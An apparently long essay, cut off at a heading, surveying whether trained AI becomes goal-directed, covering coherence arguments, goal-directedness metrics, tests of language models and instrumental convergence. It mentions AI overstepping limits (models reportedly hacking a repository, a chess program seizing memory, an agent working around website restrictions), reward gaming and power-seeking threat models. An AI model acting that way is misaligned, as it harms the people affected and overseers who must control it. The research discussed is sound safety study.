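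Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. A character dies when its health points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about such games, for instance that having more health points is always better. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but nobody knows how to count a real person's health points, and a theorem about games doesn't change that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that such a theorem could be very useful. He gave the example of a theorem showing that doctors who must decide whom to treat first do best by assigning health points to each patient, and that a bullet in the thigh subtracts five points from anyone's total. He said this would be a big step forward even if "damage" remained undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help with deciding whom to treat, and he thought economists use utilities in a similar way. But he argued that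 someone designing an artificial liver needs to understand cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, and that aiming for "the most health points" would only get in the way. He expects that anyone who wants to understand an AI's goals well will likewise have to explain its concepts, instincts and desires, and he suspects that people neglect these because they think they can talk about utilities instead.

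Another participant hoped to rescue utility functions by allowing only those that fit some assumptions about how a system thinks. Ngo was doubtful because researchers in symbolic AI, an older approach based on expressing thought in formal rules, had failed badly at translating internal concepts into mathematics.

His objection is more serious for designing AI than for forecasting its behaviour. We don't need a theory of desire to predict that the quarrelling couple will drive off. But a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances is almost exactly what "goal-directed" means in the substantive sense. Grace's argument therefore starts with a system that already has a little of the goal-directedness that the risk argument needs to establish.

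### Scoring systems by results

Training might make systems care about outcomes a little. In reinforcement learning, a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In 2026, a commenter on Shah's essay argued that his objection ignores this.

The commenter imagined an agent that trades apples, bananas and cherries in a circle, paying a penny for each swap. Like Ngo's traveller, it might prefer histories that include round trips. The commenter argued that training would eliminate any such preference. If the score depends on how much money is left at the end, an agent that goes round ten times scores thirty cents less than one that keeps its apple, so training makes circling less likely. The commenter thought this also explains why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. The commenter's real example was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models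 hacked into a repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

This is a good reason to expect fewer circular trades, but it depends entirely on what the score rewards. If developers gave points for laps round a track, the system would learn to go in circles. A habit that never affects the score, such as a twitch, could also survive, because training does not select against it.

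Another commenter replied that the argument for danger must first give a reason why outcomes would matter to the system, and then show that a highly competent system to which outcomes matter will be dangerous. Without such a reason, one can always imagine a very competent system with harmless desires, such as a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. Training can provide the reason, and companies already train AI systems in this way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for instance, a program might check whether a system's answer to a math problem is correct or whether its code passes a set of tests.

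This reply strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but it offers no proof, and it considers the possibility that AI won't important for people trying to make AI safe. According to the reply, earlier defences of the risk argument assumed that outcomes matter to the system without saying so.

Another commenter complained that the title of Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* had misled people, because Shah himself treats reward maximization as a danger and developers train current AI systems to do roughly that. Shah does discuss systems that explicitly maximize reward and might seize control of the mechanism that provides it, but he also says AI systems don't seem to have to work this way. Developers can use rewards to shape a system that never calculates how much reward it will get.

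A system can be trained on outcomes without caring about outcomes in the wider world. A chess program, for example, may train only on wins and losses and become far better than any human, yet it considers only moves on the board. One participant in the discussion of Shah's essay pointed out that nobody had seen such a program shut down other software on its computer to get more memory for its search.

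Someone else then described how a chess program could come to do this anyway. A program that examines many possible continuations may use up the computer's memory, and the operating system may shut down a different program to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces searching very widely early in the game. The program would not need any information about other software for this to happen. This example was hypothetical, but the same participant mentioned an evolved tic-tac-toe player that had learned to make the board so large that its opponents crashed.

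Such a chess program may steer towards having more memory, or it may only have acquired a habit that gets it more memory. Scoring by results can produce either kind, so to find out which it is, someone has to change the circumstances and see what it does. Suppose an engineer changes the operating system so that it shuts down the chess program instead. A program that steered towards having more memory would look for another way to get it, while one that had only the habit would keep crashing until further training removed it.

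One could avoid the problem by defining "coherent" as effective at bringing about future outcomes. Coherent systems would then be goal-directed, but the argument would be partly circular, as a defender of Shah's title observed. This definition would also differ from the one in Yudkowsky's essay, where an agent is coherent if it satisfies its own preferences well, whatever they are about.

### What customers want

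People might also build goal-directed systems because they are useful. Shah took up this possibility in a follow-up essay, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019). When readers raised economic pressure as an objection to his original essay, he replied that it was compatible with his argument.

The economic argument starts from the fact that people will pay for help achieving their goals. A system that can be given a desired result and left to find the steps is worth much more to them than one that needs instructions at every step, which saves them little work. Companies that sell the more independent kind will therefore take customers from those that don't.

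Results are often easier to score than actions. A bank can measure a trading system's profit every day, but a court may take much longer to decide whether a particular trade was legal. Developers therefore need less time to train a system to make money than to train it to make money lawfully.

On the other hand, customers rarely want a result regardless of how the system achieves it. An employer gives her staff rules as well as targets, partly because she doesn't trust them to calculate every consequence correctly. She has the same reason to restrict a machine, even one that shares her values. AI companies also don't want a malfunctioning agent to destroy their data. For many jobs, the restrictions do little to reduce a system's usefulness, since a programming agent that cares only about the quality of its code can be just as useful as one that cares about the rest of the world.

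Where restrictions do have drawbacks, those drawbacks may be tolerable. Developers could train one system purely for results, then train another to copy it except where doing so would break a rule. This might take two training runs instead of one, which is expensive but possible, and it gives no protection if the first system is already dangerous. Another method, MONA, scores each step by its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of the action. Later rewards don't count towards that score, so the system has less incentive to set up a trick that would raise its reward several steps later, but it can still learn from the overseer's view of the long term.

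The economic argument is therefore quite a strong reason to expect systems that steer towards results within a job, but a weaker reason to expect systems that care about the state of the whole world. This may change as AI becomes more capable, because owners may give it broader responsibilities, and a company that believes it is in a race may decide that restrictions aren't worthwhile.

Competition could also favor systems with very long-term goals. A participant in the discussion of Shah's essay imagined an AI that offers to let people have whatever they want until the year 2200 in exchange for everything after that. People who act as if only the near future matters would accept. This example explains how such a system could gain an advantage, but not why anyone would build one.

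### Wanting as a way of behaving

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, connects goals with ability rather than demand. He argues that the ability to solve long tasks goes together with wanting things in a behavioural sense, whether or not the system has feelings. For example, suppose an agent spends three days moving a company's payroll records to a new database. It finds another format when the export fails and asks for a new password when the old one expires. In this sense, the agent wants the records in the new database because it keeps working towards that result despite obstacles.

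In late 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a similar argument that Yudkowsky had made in a debate with Ngo. As Shah summarized it, a plan that could change the world will quickly go wrong unless someone forecasts its consequences, considers possible obstacles and searches for ways round them. Long lists of shallow rules of thumb are unlikely to be enough. A fruit trader in a simple training game can get by with "never swap an apple", but nobody could write rules in advance for everything that might go wrong with a large plan. If developers keep selecting systems that do more impressive things, they will therefore end up with systems that reason about consequences in general.

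Shah strongly agreed that high-impact plans need this kind of reasoning and that people will build systems that produce such plans. But he expected the rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. As with health points, Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's notion of consequentialism, the name for this style of reasoning, was defined well enough to support reliable predictions.

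A system may be able to plan without pursuing anything. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which finds routes for people but doesn't seek resources or try to protect itself. Kosoy objected that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people have given it, while a generally intelligent system would build its own. She also thought it made little difference who carries out a plan, because people who blindly follow a plan they can't understand are in effect an extension of the machine.

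Yudkowsky takes a similar view of systems that only state plans. He thinks plans powerful enough to save the world are dangerous in human hands as well. Shah's summary had mentioned the danger of a plan "even if there was no 'agent' that specifically wanted the goal". Yudkowsky found that notion confused and said he would try to talk without using the word "agent". In this exchange, at least, his case for danger doesn't depend on the system having an inner desire.

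*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on the "motivations and preferences" that "develop inside the AI". According to the book, these preferences will be practically impossible to predict and almost certainly different from ours, however developers train the system. Another passage describes a chatbot's friendliness as poor evidence about its internal state, because its developers trained it until it said friendly things.

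These passages need a different sense of "wanting" from the one that fits the payroll agent. In the behavioural sense, the agent wants only for the records to be in the new database, which its owner also wants. This sense depends only on how a system has behaved, so a chatbot that has always been friendly wants to be friendly and has no hidden wants. "Wanting" can also mean having an inner motive that behaviour can conceal. The agent's three days of work show that it can steer towards an outcome, but not that it has such a motive. Someone who accepts the claim about long tasks in the behavioural sense and then imagines a hidden motive has changed the meaning of "wanting".

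Soares and Yudkowsky can use "wanting" in one sense throughout if it also covers what a system would do in circumstances it has never met, especially with far more power. Their book suggests this reading when it asks how an AI will fulfil its preferences once it has "more power and ability". On this reading, friendliness in everyday conversations is only a small sample of the behaviour that matters, but success at long tasks also establishes less about what a system wants. The payroll agent worked for three days towards a result that somebody gave it. The argument needs a further premise, that such an agent would pursue results of its own after finishing the job or if it could ignore its owner.

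Barnett and colleagues think the available evidence counts against that premise. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. They compare the book's reasoning to suspicion of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. The coworker could have many motives, including poisoning everybody, but nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence. They also argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes no testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. Shah makes a similar complaint about utility functions.

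The cookie comparison leaves out the book's reason for distrust, which is that training rewards good behaviour. If an office kept rewarding people until they brought in cookies, the cookies would be weaker evidence of generosity. This objection applies mostly to what chatbots say about themselves. It applies less to good behaviour in situations that developers never trained for, although current systems can't show directly what a system would do if nobody could stop it.

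The book also compares training with evolution. It would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and it may be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, while gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think a person's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

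If Barnett and colleagues are right that people get what they train for, goal-directed AI becomes more likely, because training that rewards long-term results should produce systems that care about long-term results. The remaining disagreement is over which results those will be. Barnett and colleagues also argue that the harmful behaviour the book cites looks human rather than alien. But humans pursue lasting goals, and a reader of their article pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster.

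## How goal-directedness is measured, and what tests of language models show

A test of whether training produces goal-directed systems must be one that some systems would fail. Checking whether a utility function fits a system's behavior is not such a test, because one fits even the twitching robot's behavior. Several researchers have therefore proposed stricter definitions. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do.

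### Predicting with goals and without them

Dennett contrasts two ways of explaining behaviour. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of, while someone taking the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the claim that it wants to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a strong candidate for the intentional stance. It plays well even without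 searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, much longer than "it wants to win at Go".

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez applies the same idea to the twitching robot. One Python program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every movement the robot might make, and pick the movement that scores highest on a utility function built to fit the robot. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected utility maximizer. The robot fails this test. People who use different programming languages may disagree about how goal-directed a system is, but by no more than a fixed amount.

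Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximizer is your best way of predicting it. Shah replied that many of his relatives have no better way to predict a laptop than to suppose that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. His objection has much less force against the version about the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows. But a mouse is presumably goal-directed under either version, and mice aren't dangerous. One commenter suggested that a system is more dangerous when the best model of it treats it as a more powerful optimizer.

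Another commenter found the definition hard to use on a proposed AI design, because you have to work out what the system will do before you can tell whether the maximizer model predicts the system best. By then, you could check directly whether it deceives anyone.

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a probability. An observer starts with even odds that a system is an "agent", which pursues one of a set of goals with occasional mistakes, or a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. After she has seen some actions, Bayes' rule gives

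P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

In the test environment, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one of the balloons, while the direction of each possible device depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead.

Suppose the triangle goes ten squares in a straight line to the red balloon, and the other balloons are all behind it. For an agent that wants the red balloon, every one of these moves is the only best move. The observer doesn't know how often such an agent makes mistakes, and averaging over all error rates from 0 to 1 gives ten correct moves a probability of 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the actions have a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent. If it is a device, the observer begins with no idea of its rule. The nine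 moves across empty squares then have a probability of 1/220 and the move onto the balloon has 1/4, which makes 1/880 altogether. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/880) = 20/21,

or about 95 percent.

By contrast, a triangle that keeps circling the room along its walls is judged not to be goal-directed. It moves away from each balloon about as often as towards it, so no goal predicts its moves well. A rule with eight entries (for each of four directions, go straight if the way is clear and turn at a wall) predicts every move.

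Whether the observer judges a system to be an agent or a device depends on which devices and goals she considers. In the most general version, she considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to short ones. But any description of an agent becomes a description of a device if she adds an interpreter, a fixed-length program that works out what the agent would do. The agent description can therefore be shorter by at most the length of the interpreter. Taking computation time into account weakens this limit, but it can make everything look like an agent unless she also applies an extra penalty to goals.

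*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle, since there are usually many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Comparing predictions is still useful if this is right, but the 95 percent would then describe how well two sets of hypotheses did, rather than the triangle alone.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

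MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a verdict. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π̂(*D* | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*) ) ],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, *n* is the number of options at each decision, and the maximum is over a set of model policies π̂. The set contains, for every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, the most random policy that achieves it. "Maximum entropy" means "most random". These model policies assume nothing about the system except how well it does by U, so the method can also recognise incompetent pursuit of a goal.

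Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

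A random guess has ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because U predicts its behaviour equally well. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give its score a minus sign.)

A mouse that always goes left scores 0 if the candidate utility functions are only about cheese, because it gets the cheese half the time and predictions based on cheese are no better than guesses. But if a utility function may also depend on which way the mouse goes, "left is good" predicts every move and the mouse scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, with a rich enough set of utility functions, every policy that never randomizes gets the highest score for goal-directedness towards its own actions.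 The trivial construction therefore works again if actions count as outcomes. The researchers avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards something other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up. Penalizing complicated utility functions would also avoid it.

A language model's actions are the words it produces. Scoring a model on how well it pursues the goal of producing those words would reveal little, so researchers have to choose some effect of the words to measure instead. If they choose the wrong effect, a model that is strongly goal-directed towards something else can get a low score.

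Even with the actions excluded, the goal that best fits a policy may not be the one the policy was made for. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a small grid in which an agent must reach a target area and avoid a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the true utility function fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. The score stayed high when the method searched for a utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target area and so behaved as if its goal were to reach those few squares.

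The score also covers only the situations the system actually encounters. A utility function that predicts the system well in those situations may predict it badly in others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions, or understanding how the system works internally, might separate real goals from spurious ones.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without searching for a utility function. They ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing actions at random, or how much more likely it is under rewards that occur in only a few places than under rewards that occur everywhere. They train a classifier to estimate these ratios. In small artificial environments, the best predictor was whether a policy stayed in place, which goal-directed policies tended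 not to do. In a test on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, a classifier could distinguish versions trained to predict one random word-piece per text from versions trained to predict all of them. This shows that different training leaves detectable differences inside a model, but it falls far short of showing that either version has a goal.

### Stacking blocks

Tests of language models can support claims of very different strength. One claim is that a model chooses consistently between pairs of options. Another is that it persists with a task it has been given and adapts when something goes wrong. A third, which the argument for danger depends on, is that it has goals that last from one context to another, whether or not anyone has asked it to pursue them.

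Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied persistence within a task. (Shah is one of the paper's authors.) A model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has, and they wanted to measure only how far it uses them. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

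For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can out of two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of its abilities would give 18. If it reaches 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A less capable model would still score 1 if it made full use of its abilities.

To estimate what each model could do, the researchers gave it the parts of the task separately. In one part, the model had to find the height of a block using a measurement with a typical error of 10 percent, which it could repeat any number of times. The researchers then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully during the whole task as it did when it only had to measure.

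The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with at most five blocks in each task. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not nearly to the level it was capable of.

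The models did better at persisting through interruptions. In one task, the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. No model completed this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used their abilities almost as well as when they only had to build towers. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

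These results show partial persistence within a task, in models that are now old. They aren't evidence for or against lasting goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model with a strong goal of its own could also get a low score if that goal conflicted with the one in the prompt.

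### Keys, doors and maps

A model that makes a bad move may have a goal but have misread its surroundings. To distinguish this from having no goal, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside the model as well as at its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, a text map of a grid with walls. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

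On grids of 7 by 7 squares, 97.3 percent of the model's moves matched the best possible policy, compared with 78.7 percent on grids of 15 by 15. In the most maze-like grids, the figure was 66.6 percent. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that had merely learned to go up and to the right would have done much worse after some of these changes, so this is fairly good evidence that the model was steering towards the goal square.

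In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4 against 75.5 percent).

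Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its attraction to keys is a tendency from training that persists in a task where keys are useless, which makes it relevant to the question of which tendencies last across contexts. But it looks more like a habit than a goal. The model usually left the useless key alone when it wasn't on a shortest route, and the experiment didn't test whether the model would work to get a key.

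To study how the model represents the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks called probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best type of probe identified around 70 percent of the squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal roughly, usually within a square or two, but located the walls poorly. The researchers then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against the reconstructed grid, where on average 57.9 percent of them would have been right. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

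That conclusion calls for some caution. A move that is wrong on the real grid has a reasonable chance of being right on almost any map that misplaces the agent or the goal by a square or two. Across all its moves, the model also scored slightly worse against the reconstructed grid than against the real one, which is odd if it was acting on the reconstructed grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe, which reduces a blurred position to a single square, and the fit did improve when they allowed several candidate positions.

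Other probes found traces of a plan. A probe predicted the model's next move 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned about it and 66.5 percent afterwards. It predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing, and did best at this using activity from before the reasoning. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they edited all the layers at once, so they haven't established that the map or the plan causes the moves. Together, the probes and the model's behaviour are evidence that a goal organises what the model does during a task, and that goal came from the prompt.

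### Rankings of outcomes

The best-known claim that language models have values of their own comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

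Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers repeated questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each outcome won. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of an outcome *x* varies around a mean μ*ₓ* with a variance σ*ₓ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 1, *x* should win about 76 percent of the time.

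The fit was better for larger models. The largest models' preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes as models grew. Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

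Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI "in a meaningful sense". Fitting a utility function to a single policy is trivial, but their result is not, because they fixed the outcomes in advance and a model that answered at random would have failed. They found consistency in answers to forced choices, though, and a model could rank 500 states of the world perfectly without ever acting to bring one about. The closest they came to testing behaviour was asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, which still tested answers rather than actions. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

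The forced choice also hides a lack of preference, which is part of what the coherence debate is about. The owner of the egg and the album would have to answer "A" or "B" too, even though she has no preference between them. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, and larger models were more decisive. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives in different countries but allowed GPT-4o to say it was indifferent, and it then valued the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar result across 24 models. When they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", these answers made up between 48.2 and 100 percent of their stated preferences.

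Neutral answers don't prove that the earlier preferences were unreal. Developers may have trained a model to answer that all lives are equal, and it might do so whenever it can but still favor one option when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked directly. Answers are unstable in other surveys too. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, prevents a preference for whichever option comes first from looking like a preference for an outcome, but it can't establish what a model would do outside a questionnaire.

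### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these rankings motivate anything. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and four kinds of outcome, and utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4 percent of the others. Then they had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each task was a competition, and the prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. A panel of other models judged which piece of work was better, without knowing about the outcomes.

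If the rankings worked as incentives, the models should have written better for the outcomes they preferred. Over 8,400 pairs of prompts, the work for the preferred outcome was judged better 51.2 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work when the outcome offered was saving 1,000 lives than when they were offered nothing.

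Simply urging the models to do well produced work that won 76.8 percent of comparisons, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. This suggests that the models can easily vary the quality of their writing and that the judges can tell. The models also don't seem to have ignored the imaginary sponsor. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work that had no consequence attached, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

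This is strong evidence against inferring lasting goals directly from consistent answers, at least for the models tested, which did not include the most capable ones at the time. Models may still have dispositions that carry over from one task to another. Their worse work for harmful causes, across several kinds of writing, looks like such a disposition, though the forced-choice rankings did not predict it well.

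*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a gap in models' choices as well as in the quality of their work. The models played games in which their decisions affected their own payoff, a partner's payoff and the environment. In the final round they had nothing left to plan for, so preferences fitted to their answers should have predicted their choices directly. The predictions and the choices differed most consistently over the model's own payoff.

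### Systematic and random errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a delivery cart that should stop at a line overshoots it by 1 metre half the time and by 5 metres the other half. Its average overshoot is 3 metres, so its squared bias is 9. The variance is 4, and the mean squared error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. Variance therefore accounts for 4/13 of the error, or about 31 percent. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". It has little to do with coherence in the sense of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since it compares results with a correct answer and doesn't involve preferences.

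The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Part of this rise could be because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts at the same question also had a larger share of error due to variance, though they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

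Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining errors on easy questions, but the same or a larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

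Hägele and colleagues expect future failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results do count against strong persistence within a task, because a model that steered reliably towards one result would get similar results each time. (Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but a system acting in the world can't usually take back an action and try again.)

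The results are much weaker evidence about lasting goals, because bias isn't the same as a goal. A program that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has pure bias and no goal. Conversely, a model with the goal of hiding a flaw in its code might do so differently each time, so its test results could vary a lot. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe there was little difference between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, and those are the cases that most concern people who expect AI to acquire dangerous goals.

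### Dispositions and lasting goals

All these tests give models small tasks with artificial stakes. In real work, persistence within a task could be dangerous by itself. For example, a model updating records on a company's website might run into a restriction and find a way around it instead of stopping.

Such a model can do damage while completing its task, even if it has no goals that last beyond that task. Working around an obstacle to the task is no evidence that it has such goals.

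Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse when their work would fund harmful causes. This result is harder to explain as persistence, because the models did less well at the task in the prompt, so it comes closer than the others to evidence of something that lasts across contexts.

A model could be disposed to do such work badly without having the goal of preventing the harm. A model with only the disposition would write a poor essay when winning would fund something harmful, but do nothing else to prevent the harm. A model with the goal would also interfere during unrelated tasks, for instance by damaging the sponsor's files if it came across them while fixing a bug. Zhou and Ackerman's comparison can't distinguish the two, because it varied only what the prompt said would happen if the model's work won.

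## From having goals to seeking power over humans

A system can have lasting goals and still be harmless. One example is the delivery cart that steers towards dry parcels, which has a goal in the substantive sense. Step 4 of the standard argument, that a capable system with the wrong goals is dangerous, therefore needs separate support. That support is usually *instrumental convergence*, the claim that a few means, such as resources and survival, serve a wide range of final goals. Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which won't let anyone turn it off, is an early example. But the meaning of "instrumental convergence", like that of "goal-directed", can shift partway through an argument.

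### Money and bank robbery

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that go by this name:

- *Goal Realization*: some means would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

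Applied to the cart, Goal Realization is the claim that a bigger battery would help it deliver dry parcels and do almost any other job. Goal Pursuit adds that the cart would go out of its way to get one. If Catastrophic Goal Pursuit were true of the cart, the cart would try to take over everyone's electricity supply permanently.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Most people expect they would fail, but most also find the idea of having such control unappealing.

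The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of instrumental convergence in 2012. He wrote that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His definition includes the first claim and an inference to the second. Thorstad points out that several later writers define the thesis as the first claim alone. For instance, Bales and two co-authors call certain subgoals "useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals". An argument that AI will disempower humanity needs the third claim, so evidence for the first leaves most of the argument unsupported.

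Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds the same shift in the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean that something would be useful to have or that it would be rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take to get.

Some people reply that a superintelligent system could get money or technology at a much lower cost than a human can. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the system's desires. This is only partly right, because greater ability does reduce some costs, such as hours of work and the risk of failure, for any system that minds them. But it doesn't reduce the cost of an act that the system objects to in itself, as in Thorstad's bank example.

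### Burning somebody else's bits

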